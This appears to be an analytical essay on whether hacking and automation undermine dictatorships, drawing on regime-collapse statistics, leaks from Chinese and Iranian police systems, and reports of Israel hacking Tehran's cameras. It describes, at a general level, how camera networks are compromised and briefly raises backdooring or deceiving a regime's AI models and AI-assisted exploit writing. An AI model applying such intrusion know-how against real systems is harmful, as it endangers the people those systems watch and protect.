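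Democracies were better at exposing the failures afterwards, though this doesn't show that they detect intruders sooner. Greece's parliament took testimony and later released hundreds of pages of it under a freedom of information request. In the United States, a senator and congressional investigators publicized faults that officials had missed or kept quiet about.

### Evidence that would support the reply

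A fair test would compare how long the same software fault lasts in similar equipment under different governments. The countries should be similarly wealthy, because a poor dictatorship may repair its systems late for lack of engineers. Researchers can often tell from outside whether an internet-connected device is running outdated software. Suppose (the figures are invented) that it took 30 days to repair half of the affected devices in democracies and 200 days in dictatorships. That would support the reply, especially if the gap were widest in police systems, where secrecy is strictest.

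Salt Typhoon could provide another comparison. The FBI says the group hit organizations in more than 80 countries, according to ITPro. If some of those countries are dictatorships, researchers could compare when each government found the hackers. But a dictatorship that announces nothing may have missed the intrusion, or it may have found and removed the hackers within a week.

Leaked internal records could help distinguish between those possibilities. The most useful would show when a technician first reported a fault, what his superiors did about it and what happened to him. Repeated cases of buried reports and punished technicians would be strong evidence for the reply, as would intruders returning through a hole that earlier victims had reported. Records of prompt repairs would count against it, and these could exist even for breaches hidden from the public, because a dictatorship can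 keep a breach secret and still order every police department to fix the fault overnight.

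## The case that regimes fall when people defect, not when machines fail

A dictatorship can leave a security flaw in its police database unfixed for years and stay in power, as long as its soldiers and officials keep obeying. Some scholars therefore look for the causes of a regime's fall in the loyalty of the people who serve it. In their view, a hack or leak may embarrass a government, or harm it by exposing its spies, but the government falls when the people who carry out its orders defect by refusing, deserting or changing sides, often encouraged by street protests. The research behind this view is about coups and protests and rarely mentions hacking, so its conclusion about machines is an inference.

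Romania in December 1989 is a standard example. After riots in the town of Timișoara, the government called a rally in Bucharest so that the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, could condemn them. The crowd of roughly 100,000 instead demanded that he step down, as the political scientist Milan Svolik recounts in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*. Ceaușescu promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and he and his wife were executed after a summary military trial.

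According to *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania*, soldiers and, to a lesser degree, the Securitate secret police were reluctant to repress the protesters, and stopped once they saw that nobody could save the regime. A group of lower-ranking party officials, retired generals and Securitate officers had also been plotting against Ceaușescu, and they used the uprising to take over.

### How dictators and dictatorships end

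Regime insiders have removed far more dictators than popular uprisings have. Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by some route other than a natural death or a constitutional process, such as an election or a hereditary succession. He could establish clearly what happened to 303 of them. Regime insiders removed 205 of those, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

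Svolik calls every removal by an insider a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. His count includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the removal of Ghana's president by army officers in 1966. He explains the pattern by dictators' need for allies. Few dictators have enough resources to control a population alone, so they share power with generals, party figures and other elites. No court can enforce this bargain, so the allies' only real protection is the threat to replace the dictator.

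The 36 assassinations and foreign interventions, about one case in eight, fit the defection view less well, because an outsider can sometimes kill or overthrow a ruler whose own people are still loyal. But removing a ruler often leaves the regime in place. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz define a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine which interests the leadership group represents and whether those interests can constrain the dictator. When Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, took his place and the regime continued.

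The data set by Geddes and colleagues covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. *Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018), by the same three researchers, found that a dictator's death is most dangerous to his regime when he has gathered great power in his own hands.

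Coups have also become rarer. According to Frantz and colleagues, coups ended roughly a third of the 198 autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16 percent. From 2001 to 2017, coups ended about 9 percent and protests 23 percent. The recent figures are based on only about four coups and ten protests, and the researchers' publications differ on elections. In their working paper, elections and protests are equally common endings, but in the magazine article by Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 19 regimes lost power through elections, nearly twice as many as through protests. According to both, many of those elections followed mass protest.

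Among individual autocrats who lost power, the share toppled by revolts also rose, from 4 percent during the Cold War to 12 percent afterwards, according to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*.

However, crowds win when part of the regime stops cooperating, and they rarely overpower an army. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) reviews 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a national leadership or gain territorial independence. Among the 565 that had ended, about 51 percent of the nonviolent campaigns and about 26 percent of the violent ones succeeded, meaning they achieved their goal within a year of their peak.

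Chenoweth attributes the gap to the size and variety of unarmed movements, which can draw in far more kinds of people than a guerrilla army can and so have more ways to reach the people the regime depends on. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners came to support the movement against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. Chenoweth judges that such defections, together with mass participation, have mattered much more than the behavior of foreign governments.

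Campaigns have been losing more often, though. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from 65 percent in the 1990s to below 34 percent after 2010, and only 8 percent of violent ones succeeded after 2010. Chenoweth attributes this mainly to the movements themselves, which rely too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. Their average peak participation also fell, from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010. Chenoweth gives less weight to improvements in government repression. The two explanations are hard to separate, because surveillance may be one reason the crowds are smaller, and dictatorships that increased their digital repression did see fewer protests.

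All these figures are limited as evidence about machines because they record how a ruler fell, and much less about why his allies acted when they did. If a leaked file convinced a group of generals that the president was about to arrest them, and they deposed him first, Svolik would count it as a coup. Few of the dictators in his data had a computerized enforcement system that anyone could have hacked, so the absence of regimes that fell to hackers proves little. The argument that regimes fall through defection rather than machine failure therefore has to rest on how defection works.

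### How defection spreads

An officer who refuses an order alone will probably go to prison. If half the garrison refuses with him, he is much safer, and he may end up on the winning side. His choice therefore depends on what he expects the others to do, which he can't easily find out because officers who dislike the government hide it. Kuran (1989) argues that revolutions that seem inevitable in hindsight surprise so many people mainly because opinions like these are hidden. A government that most of its servants privately despise can look secure to everyone, including them, until a few people act openly.

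A small model of ten officers makes this precise. Each officer has a threshold, the number of colleagues he must see defect before he defects too. An officer with a threshold of 0 defects without waiting for anyone, and one with a threshold of 9 waits for everyone else. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Thresholds | Officers who defect |
|---|---|---|
| A. Before any attack | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | None |
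| B. A leak angers one of the boldest officers | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | All ten |
| C. The same leak, but the third officer is slightly more cautious | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Two |
| D. The leak in A affects only the most cautious officer | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | None |
| E. The group in C, with no leak, on a night when the cameras fail and everyone feels a little safer | 0, 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | All ten |

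In situation A nobody wants to go first, so the unit looks perfectly loyal. In situation B hackers publish files showing that the secret police bugged one officer's home, and he walks out. The other officer with a threshold of 1 follows him, those two bring out the officer with a threshold of 2, and so on until nobody is left. In situation C the same leak brings out two officers, but the third needs to see three defectors, so the mutiny stops and the police arrest both men. A leak can therefore end a regime or only send two men to prison, depending on a difference between units that an outside observer could hardly have seen beforehand.

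An attack can work in this way only if officers know about it. If a foreign service secretly reads a police database for five years, no officer becomes more willing to defect, because nobody inside learns of the breach. Publishing the files might make some of them more willing. Foreign services most value espionage that stays secret, which is also the kind least likely to start a mutiny.

Disabling a system has mixed effects on defection. A camera failure makes officers feel safer refusing orders only if they notice it and expect it to last, and if the same failure cuts the phones, they can't see who else has refused. An attack can also raise officers' thresholds for defecting. Chenoweth lists stoking fears of foreign conspiracies among the ways entrenched regimes keep their supporters, and a hack from abroad gives the regime a real conspiracy to cite.

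Officers also think about what will happen to them if the regime falls. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 percent of leaders in personalist dictatorships, where one man controls policy and appointments, faced exile, prison or death after losing power, compared with 37 percent in regimes dominated by a party. Personalist dictatorships often fight to the end. These figures cover only leaders, but a police officer named in a leaked list of torturers has a similar reason to fear a change of government. The leak could give him more reason to stay with the regime, while driving away a colleague with a clean record.

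Threshold models have critics. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) traces the popular idea of a "Twitter Revolution" in the Arab countries to these theories and argues that the popular idea leaves out important things. Even in the simplest threshold model, it makes sense that people watch those they know more closely than strangers in a distant city. In an army, ten refusals in one barracks may therefore achieve more than a hundred scattered across the country.

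The model is also very hard to test, because nobody can measure an officer's threshold in advance, and afterwards one can always find a set of thresholds that fits what happened. It is nearly useless for predicting the result of a particular shock, although it is good at explaining why the same shock produces different results.

### Regimes that need fewer people

The evidence for this view comes from regimes run by people. Replacing informants with software does not by itself undermine the view, since many dictators ruled with few informants. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues put the ratio of security personnel and informants to citizens at 1 to 40 in North Korea, but 1 to 5,090 in Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Saddam still needed people willing to use force, and Ceaușescu fell when his army stopped using it.

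Automated force would be a bigger change. If a regime needs six of its ten officers to hold the capital, five defections are enough to bring it down. If machines let two officers do the same work, it can survive eight. The ruler would presumably keep the two most cautious officers, one who would defect only after eight colleagues had and one who would wait for nine. Each would have only one colleague, so neither would ever see that many defect. If they respond to the share of colleagues who defect rather than the number, one could bring the other with him, but someone would still have to go first. A machine also never hesitates in front of a crowd, so it gives the officers no sign that obedience is failing.

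The closest historical parallel, though a rough one, is what Svolik calls established autocrats, rulers so powerful that their allies could no longer credibly threaten them. None of the following three fell to his inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign occupier brought down Saddam, and a popular uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi in Libya. If automation produces more rulers like these, coups would become even rarer, and revolts and foreign attacks would bring down a larger share of the dictators who fall. Nobody has yet observed a regime that can do without willing police and soldiers, so the historical record can neither confirm nor rule this out.

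### The points in dispute

Some people think automation protects dictators, some think it makes them vulnerable, and others think loyalty decides whether they survive. These groups disagree on five points that evidence can help settle.

- Who can get in? If only a few vetted employees can reach the important systems, automation favors the ruler. If suppliers, contractors, foreign services and amateur hackers get in regularly, it doesn't.
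- Can anyone turn or fool the AI models? A ruler who replaces officers with software has gained little if an enemy can plant a backdoor in it or feed it false threats. Those who stress loyalty would add that a deceived model matters most when it leads a ruler to arrest his own supporters.
- Do the defenses work, and what do they cost? A government can buy domestic chips, keep its databases apart and watch its own technicians. Each measure may also make the system slower, dearer or less accurate.
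- How much does outside help achieve? Chenoweth's history suggests that foreign governments matter less than the movement's own strength. That history is mostly about aid and diplomatic pressure, and tools that get people past a filter, or sanctions that cut off chips, could work differently.
- Does technical damage change who rules? It could do so directly, by leaving a government unable to find or stop its opponents, or only through the decisions of people who see the damage and defect. Belarus and Iran, where hackers have done serious damage, are the nearest things to a test.

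## Hacks and leaks of police and censorship systems

Past leaks help show who can get into enforcement systems. Between 2019 and 2025, hackers, researchers and probably some employees obtained records from police forces, a prison, a court and several surveillance companies in China, Iran and Belarus. The table lists eight of the most instructive cases. It leaves out thefts by the Cyber Partisans, Belarusian hackers who combined data theft with sabotage.

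| Published | System | What got out | Route | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | SenseNets, a facial recognition company active in Xinjiang | Personal details and movements of about 2.5 million people | Open database | The database went offline |
| August 2021 | Security cameras in Evin prison, Tehran | Video of guards beating prisoners | Intrusion | An official apology and criminal cases against six guards |
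| April 2022 | Kipod, a video surveillance platform in Belarus | 1.2 GB of video and other data | Intrusion | None known (EU sanctions came earlier) |
| 2022 | Police networks in two Xinjiang counties | Internment records, speeches and more than 5,000 photographs | Intrusion | Families abroad found missing relatives |
| June 2022 | Shanghai police database | Records on a billion people, by the seller's count | Open database | Officials questioned the cloud provider and censored discussion |
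| February 2024 | i-Soon, which hacks for Chinese police and intelligence | Internal messages and client records | Probably an insider | A police inquiry in China |
| February 2024 | Revolutionary Court, Tehran | More than 3 million files | Intrusion, by the group's account | Journalists abroad learned they were targets |
| September 2025 | Geedge Networks, which sells internet filters | 572 GiB of documents and software | Unknown | Longer lists of censored websites |

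### Databases without a password

In February 2019 Victor Gevers, a security researcher at the Dutch non-profit GDI Foundation, found a database belonging to SenseNets, a Shenzhen company that works with Chinese police. It contained the ID numbers, addresses, ethnicities and employers of people in Xinjiang, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China data leak exposes mass surveillance across Muslim Xinjiang* (2019). South China Morning Post's *How an exposed Chinese database gave a glimpse of real-time monitoring* reports that it also tracked their locations, logging more than 6.7 million coordinates in 24 hours, with notes on whether someone had been at a mosque, hotel or restaurant.

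The database had been open to anyone since the previous July. Gevers said every visitor had full administrative rights, so an intruder could have altered the records as well as read them, for example by adding a false mosque visit. There is no public evidence that anyone did this, but outsiders can't rule it out without the server's logs. The database went offline after Gevers warned the company.

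The Shanghai police made much the same mistake with far more data. On 30 June 2022, an anonymous seller called ChinaDan offered 23.88 terabytes of what the seller said were police records for 10 bitcoin, then about $200,000 (Global Voices Advox, *Possible police database breach exposes at least 1 billion citizens' personal data*, 2022). Journalists confirmed details in a sample the seller released, but nobody has publicly verified that the records cover one billion people.

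Hmaidi and Arcesati, of the German think tank MERICS, write in *Shanghai police-database breach exposes lax data protection* that the database required no credentials, had been open for more than a year and ran on software from 2017. The hackers wiped the original and left a ransom note before putting their copy up for sale. They probably got in through a management dashboard left on the internet without a password, according to Dark Reading's *Big Questions Remain Around Massive Shanghai Police Data Breach*.

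The sample also suggests that the police would have had trouble using the data themselves. It gave no ethnicity for 76 percent of the people and recorded dates in three formats. Hmaidi and Arcesati conclude that China's attempts to predict crime and dissent from such data were still at an early stage.

### Intruders

In August 2021 a group calling itself Edalat-e Ali (Ali's Justice) sent news outlets footage from the security cameras at Evin, a Tehran prison that holds many political prisoners. Amnesty International's *Leaked video footage from Evin prison offers rare glimpse of cruelty* (2021) analyzes 16 clips, the oldest from 2015. Seven show guards beating or otherwise mistreating prisoners. In one, guards drag a frail man who had fainted along the ground and up a staircase. The Record's *Hacktivists leak videos of abuse in Iran Evin prison* (2021) reports that the group also released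 a video of the prison's control room in which the group's message takes over the screens, so it could disable at least part of the system as well as obtain footage from it.

The same group published files from the Tehran Revolutionary Court in February 2024 and said it had entered the court's case management system. According to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, the files list 44 journalists and media activists whom the authorities had targeted. Reason's *China and Iran Have Their WikiLeaks Moment* describes a secret list of Iranian athletes to be arrested if they came home. It also describes a memo about the family of Mahsa Amini, whose death in police custody in 2022 set off a national uprising. According to the memo, a short interview in which her father talked about her illnesses would be "very effective". State media did quote him as saying she had been ill before, but he soon accused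 the government of lying about her death.

Edalat-e Ali says its members live and work in Iran, but nobody has confirmed this. If some of them work in the prison service or the courts, its leaks were partly the work of insiders. People who leak documents have good reasons to mislead others about how they got them. An employee is safer if the police are looking for a hacker, and a foreign intelligence service may prefer to pass for a group of dissidents.

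A person who had hacked the police computers of Konasheher and Tekes, two counties in Xinjiang, offered the files to the researcher Adrian Zenz without conditions and explained how they had decrypted some of them. *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022) reports that spreadsheets from Konasheher cover about 286,000 people, almost the county's entire population. The spreadsheets indicate that more than 12 percent of adults from the county's ethnic minorities were in some form of internment in 2017 and 2018. Zenz could confirm that 2,884 of the people photographed in the files had been detained.

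To authenticate the material, he compared ID numbers attached to the photographs with other files and outside sources, and matched images of buildings to satellite pictures. He concedes that someone could leak forgeries to discredit research on Xinjiang, but argues that only the Chinese government could have produced a set this large. Image generators probably weaken that argument for future leaks, though forgers would still have to match outside records.

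Hackers stole much less from Kipod, a platform made by the company Synesis that recognizes faces on camera footage in Belarus. They said they got in during August 2020 and published the data in April 2022 because the Belarusian government had taken control of the system. *Pomsta za Ukrajinu. Hackeři zveřejnili videa z běloruského dohledového systému* (Novinky.cz, 2022) notes that the videos were old by then but could still help Belarusians work out where the cameras were.

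### Contractors and insiders

Companies owned several of these systems. A contractor may hold data from many police forces and be less careful with it than the police are.

i-Soon's own business was breaking into email accounts and networks for the Chinese state. In February 2024 someone posted its internal documents on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Two analysts quoted in KrebsOnSecurity's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) think an employee was responsible. Staff morale was low, and whoever published the files had registered an email account for the purpose a month earlier. This shows motive and planning, but an outsider can plan too. A Google analyst quoted by Reason thought that a rival contractor or a foreign intelligence service could also have done it.

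On 11 September 2025, a collective called Enlace Hacktivista released source code, work logs and internal messages from Geedge Networks, an exporter of internet filters, and from a related laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, founded Geedge in 2018. In *Geedge & MESA Leak*, Wu calls the release the largest leak of internal documents in the firewall's history. The security company DomainTools writes in *A Deep Dive into China's 500GB+ Censorship Data Breach* that the source could plausibly have been an insider or an outside attacker. Its report *The Knownsec Leak* covers a similar leak from Knownsec, another Chinese contractor, whose main clients include police bureaus.

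Zenz provides something closer to a count of routes. He lists eight publications of internal documents about Xinjiang between 2019 and 2022:

- Four came from anonymous sources in Xinjiang, although two of these were releases from the same set of papers.
- One, the Xinjiang Police Files, came from hacking.
- One, a police database from the regional capital with about 250 million entries, was either leaked or hacked.
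- One came from chat groups that local officials used, where Zenz found the files without hacking anything.
- One was a report that a university had published openly.

People inside Xinjiang supplied the most secret material, including speeches by the central leadership. The largest collections of data came mostly from networks and chat groups. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a government that replaces officials with software may lose fewer secrets to insiders who object to its actions, but more secrets in bulk. Insiders also leak for money, as in Russia, where some officials sell personal records.

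### What the Geedge files taught researchers

Many researchers who measure censorship choose which websites to test from Tranco, a ranking of the million most popular sites, or from the test lists of Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group. Volunteers fill the Citizen Lab lists with sites that governments are likely to block. A site that is neither popular nor obviously sensitive can be missing from both sources.

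In *Geedge Cases* (2026), Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues used the leak to look for such sites. They searched all 572 GiB for anything that looked like a web domain, such as example.org, and found about 14.4 million candidates, of which 6.9 million existed. They then tested each domain 25 times from inside China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria. In China they counted a domain as censored if the network returned a forged answer when their computer looked up its address. In the other countries they looked for connections that broke off after their computer had sent the site's name, which is a less reliable sign because connections also fail for reasons other than censorship.

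Of the censored domains in the leak, 298,955 (93.7 percent) were on neither the Tranco list nor the Citizen Lab lists.

The leaked collection is almost seven times as long as Tranco and would contain many more blocked sites even if it were no better targeted, so the proportion blocked is a fairer comparison than the number. In China, 3.2 percent of the leaked domains were censored, compared with 0.8 percent of Tranco and 41 percent of Citizen Lab's short list for the country. The leak was a better guide to censorship than popularity, but a much worse one than human judgment. It also lacked about half of the censored sites on Tranco and three-quarters of those on Citizen Lab's combined lists, so researchers still need all three.

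Few of the leaked files are blocklists. The file with the most censored domains seems to be a log of observed traffic, probably from Ethiopia, which suggests that Geedge could see some of its customers' data. The study shows which of these sites the four countries block, but not whether Geedge's equipment does the blocking. The team also had no suitable computers to test from in Ethiopia or Kazakhstan, two of Geedge's known customers.

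DomainTools claims that the leak made much of China's detection technology obsolete. In tests after the release, Sheffey and colleagues still found more than 218,000 of the leaked domains blocked in China, so the ordinary website filter was working. The leak may have been more useful to developers of circumvention tools, the software that people use to get past censorship. The files list servers that belong to such tools, so the developers can see what the censors had already found.

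### How much AI had to do with it

Published accounts of the eight cases do not describe anyone fooling an AI model, poisoning its training data or taking control of it. SenseNets and Kipod used facial recognition, but Gevers needed only an internet connection to open the SenseNets database. The SenseNets and Shanghai exposures were ordinary negligence, and the other cases were break-ins or thefts that any large organization might suffer. AI did make some of the losses bigger, because a company without automated tracking could hardly have compiled the daily movements of 2.5 million people.

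AI hacking tools may change who can carry out the harder break-ins. They would have made little difference in Shanghai, where there was no password to get past. Breaking into the Xinjiang police networks took more skill, and a model that can find weaknesses and write the code to exploit them could let an amateur attempt what previously required an expert. Defenders can use the same model to check their own systems, and they know how those systems are built. But they also have to fix what it finds, and the tools probably favor attackers where repairs are slow, as they are likely to be in a police force that runs five-year-old software. Companies that run the strongest models can refuse hacking requests and may be able to identify who made them, so dissidents would often have to rely on open-weight models, which tend to be less capable. Well-funded intelligence services are therefore likely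 to benefit first. The shorter the lag between the best closed models and the open ones, the less time a regime has to repair its systems before amateurs can attack them too.

### What the leaks changed

The Evin footage had the clearest effect on a government. The head of Iran's prisons accepted responsibility for "unacceptable behaviours", and prosecutors opened criminal cases against six guards, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran opens cases against prison guards following leaked videos of abuse* (2021). Officials had previously denied such abuse.

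The admission was limited, though. Former prisoners told RFE/RL that the videos showed the public wards but not the section run by the Revolutionary Guards' intelligence branch, where prisoners report torture. One of them, Reza Alijani, expected the footage to make the authorities' work harder but not to change how they operate. Video the group released later shows up to 50 prisoners in rooms with beds for about 30, but RFE/RL could not verify it, and it is unclear when it was recorded.

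Publishing the court files did not slow the courts. By March 2026, two years later, they had processed more than 10,000 cases from protest-related arrests and had reportedly held more than 1,400 online sessions in a single day, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Iran's Revolutionary Courts Deploy "Maximum Elimination" Strategy Against Dissidents*.

The Xinjiang leaks did more for victims' families and researchers than for the people in the camps. Radio Free Asia's *Uyghurs abroad in shock after finding relatives listed in leaked police files* reports that some Uyghurs abroad learned what had happened to their relatives. By February 2022, the files from the officials' chat groups accounted for nearly half of the people in a public database of victims interned under Chen Quanguo, the region's former party secretary. VOA reports that the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the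 police files as a smear. The regional authorities had already ordered local offices in October 2019 to move files to secured or offline systems and to remove evidence of people's "detention status". The police files end in 2018, so they can't show whether the order worked.

It is harder to show that the leaks led to sanctions or prosecutions. The European Union had sanctioned Synesis before the Kipod data appeared. In March 2025 the United States charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers with hacking, and alleged that the company had sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least 43 police and intelligence bureaus. All ten defendants were still at large. The US Justice Department's announcement, *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025), does not mention the leak. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* had suggested that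 the leak might affect future American legal action, but also predicted that i-Soon would carry on with minor adjustments.

The leaks also harmed many of the people the police had been watching. The Shanghai records included phone numbers, national ID numbers and criminal records. ASIS International, a security professionals' association, reports that the records attracted new users to the hacking forum where they were for sale. The authorities blocked the forum, censored online discussion and summoned executives of Alibaba, whose cloud service hosted the database. The censorship may have kept some victims from learning that they were at risk.

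Activists who publish a leak can reduce the harm to people whose data it contains by removing private details, but that takes time and can make the evidence harder to check. Edalat-e Ali put the Iranian court files on a searchable public website. The website for the Xinjiang Police Files shows photographs of detainees, which can help relatives find them, but the detainees had no chance to consent. According to DomainTools, the Geedge files also contain logs of internet users' connections. Anyone, including other governments, can download the files.

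### Breaches that nobody announces

Only published breaches can be counted, and several of these stayed secret for a long time. The Evin hackers said they had broken in months before they released the footage, and the Iranian government had disclosed nothing. About 20 months passed between the reported Kipod intrusion and its publication. Wu writes that a research consortium spent nine months on the Geedge files, so someone had apparently copied them well before the public release. Each breach became known because someone chose to publish it, which a foreign intelligence service that wanted to keep its access would not have done.

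Archives of internet scans could help establish how often police databases are left open. Some services regularly search the internet for exposed servers and keep the results. Hmaidi and Arcesati used one of these, LeakIX, to establish how long the Shanghai database had been accessible. Researchers could count the police systems that appear in such archives and compare the total with the number of known leaks. This would show how many databases were unprotected, but not how many had been copied. Server logs could show how many were copied, if the police or their cloud provider had kept the logs and no intruder had altered them. The best evidence of break-ins to protected systems would probably be the internal records of intelligence services or of a fallen regime's security investigators.

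## The hacking of Tehran's cameras by foreign intelligence

On 28 February 2026, an Israeli air strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, at his compound near Pasteur Street in Tehran. The strike was part of the opening attack of a joint American and Israeli war on Iran. Two days later, the Financial Times reported that Israel had been watching the area for years through Tehran's traffic cameras. An Iranian member of parliament had said publicly in 2025 that Israel controlled the city's cameras, but the accounts of how the cameras helped to kill Khamenei come mainly from anonymous sources.

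### What the reports claim

The Financial Times report in The News International's *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier, and that encrypted footage went to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel. One of them said a particular camera showed where senior officials' guards and drivers parked their own cars.

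Three weeks later the Associated Press published *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026), an investigation that also relied on two unnamed sources, an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation. Both said that hacked cameras had helped and described the view of the parked cars. Only the person briefed on the operation said that Israel had access to almost all the cameras. CNN, in a report carried by ABC15, cited an Israeli official who also said the hack dated back years.

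These five sources may not be independent. The same person could have spoken to more than one reporter, and the account from the briefing matches the Financial Times report almost point by point. Israeli officials also have reasons to advertise their reach and to draw attention to methods they could do without. The Israeli prime minister's office did not respond to the Associated Press, and the CIA declined to comment to the Financial Times.

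Some support comes from Iran and predates the killing. In 2022 a hacking group claimed to have entered more than 5,000 cameras around Tehran. In June 2025 Israel bombed a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council and injured President Masoud Pezeshkian. That September Mahmoud Nabavian, a senior member of parliament, said that Israel had found the meeting through the city's cameras and controlled all those at intersections. In November a Tehran city councillor, Mehdi Abbasi, implicitly confirmed that camera images had gone abroad, according to Iran International's *Tehran city official confirms traffic-camera images were used by Israel* (2025). Neither man offered technical proof, but they had little to gain by exaggerating their own side's failure. The evidence that Israel had access to the network is therefore fairly strong, though the evidence that it had access to nearly every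 camera is weaker.

It is also unclear what access to a camera meant in practice. If Tehran had 10,000 traffic cameras and each produced one megabit of video a second (both figures are invented), copying everything would move about 108 terabytes out of Iran every day. Encryption would hide the content of the traffic but not its size. Traffic Technology Today, a trade magazine, infers that Iran either did not monitor outgoing data or could not tell the leak from legitimate traffic. Another possibility is that Israel could open almost any camera but copied footage from only a few at a time.

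Nobody has published how Israel hacked Tehran's cameras. Alexander Bortnikov, the director of Russia's FSB, said in May 2026 that the attackers had used backdoors in the software of Tehran's video systems. Kyiv Post's *Russia Warns Smart Cameras Could Expose Leaders’ Locations* notes that he gave no evidence. He was also warning his audience against Western technology, but much of Iran's electronic equipment is Chinese.

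### How much the cameras contributed

According to the Financial Times, the cameras were one of hundreds of streams of intelligence. They were most useful for revealing habits. Algorithms helped turn sightings and other data into files on individual guards, which listed their addresses, working hours, routes to work and the officials they usually protected. A guard's car in its usual place could suggest that the official he protected was nearby.

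AI made it practical to search so much video. The Financial Times returned to the subject in June, in an article published by The Irish Times as *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026). Older software could look for a few dozen preset things, such as a face or a number plate. Newer systems let an analyst type a description, such as two men exchanging a bag or a car that has passed the same spot several times. These models typically convert pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, as a face matcher does with faces, and engineers train them so that a sentence's numbers are close to those of the pictures it describes. The article says Israeli officers used these advances to find patterns in the bodyguards' behavior. People still checked the results, and Israeli doctrine requires two senior officers to confirm separately where a target is and who is with them.

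One of the Financial Times' sources said intercepted signals, including data from the cameras and from hacked phone networks, showed that Khamenei's meeting was going ahead. During the attack, Israel also disrupted parts of about a dozen phone masts near Pasteur Street, so that anyone calling to warn the guards would hear a busy signal.

Both sources said the CIA had something more concrete, a human source. The New York Times also reported that the CIA had learned where and when Khamenei would meet his senior officials, according to *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026). The New York Times said this intelligence led the allies to delay an attack planned for Friday night, while the Associated Press's source said it led them to bring the operation forward.

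Traffic Technology Today overstates the cameras' role when it credits them with all the information Israel needed. They probably made the strike easier to plan and gave commanders more confidence in it, but the timing seems to have depended more on the human source. Khamenei also made himself easier to find by not living in hiding. One person told the Financial Times that Israel's bombs could not have reached him in either of his two bunkers. It is unknown whether Israel could have killed him that morning without the cameras.

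Similar tools failed to find Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas, who avoided cameras. Israel and its allies searched for him partly with software that analyzes how people walk. Israeli soldiers killed him in October 2024 in what the military called a chance encounter.

The June article says the cameras were also used against people who enforce the regime's orders. Iran installed new cameras to watch the protests of December 2025 and identify protesters. An official from the region said that Israel hacked these in real time and learned who belonged to the Basij, a paramilitary force that the government uses against crowds. When Basij members set up checkpoints in March, Israel could reportedly identify them even when they weren't wearing their usual camouflage jackets, by combining footage from traffic cameras, dashboard cameras and drones with car registrations. This claim is less well sourced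 than the account of the guards.

### Why camera networks are easy to enter

Anyone can watch the feeds from many cameras. Paul Marrapese, an American security researcher, told the Associated Press that a scan in 2026 had found nearly three million unprotected camera feeds around the world, almost 2,000 of them in Iran. Other cameras require a password but still accept the manufacturer's default. Old software also makes cameras vulnerable. For RFE/RL's *China's Hikvision, Dahua Security Cameras Heighten Risks Of Russian Attacks On Ukraine*, a specialist broke into a 2015 camera by Hikvision, one of the two dominant Chinese makers, in about 15 minutes.

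A maker's cloud connection can expose a camera even if nobody can reach it directly from the internet. The camera regularly contacts the maker's server so that its owner can watch from a phone, and the server connects anyone who presents the right device number, which the owner cannot change. In 2019 Marrapese found flaws in millions of such devices that let him locate individual cameras and take full control of them without a password. He explains in Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* that some makers also use customers' cameras to relay other customers' video, so someone watching that traffic could intercept passwords and pictures.

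A government can avoid both problems by putting its cameras on a private network, which Matt Brown, another security researcher quoted by Scientific American, says is hard to enter. But he says the designers of such networks often assume nobody hostile will get inside, so they leave the cameras without passwords. He suspects this happened in Iran. An intelligence agency could buy the models Iran uses and test them in its own laboratory for unknown flaws, tamper with equipment on its way to the buyer, or recruit one employee.

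Newer cameras carry chips that analyze the image on the spot, so some send out numerical descriptions of faces along with the video. Brown found more than 150 license-plate readers broadcasting each passing car's plate, make and model to the open internet. A foreign service that breaks into cameras like these gets data that the owner's software has already sorted, which may save it the same work that the software was meant to save the police.

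Kang and Mednick report that sanctions make it hard for Iran to get current hardware and software, and that many Iranians use old systems and pirated copies of Windows.

### Hacked cameras in other countries

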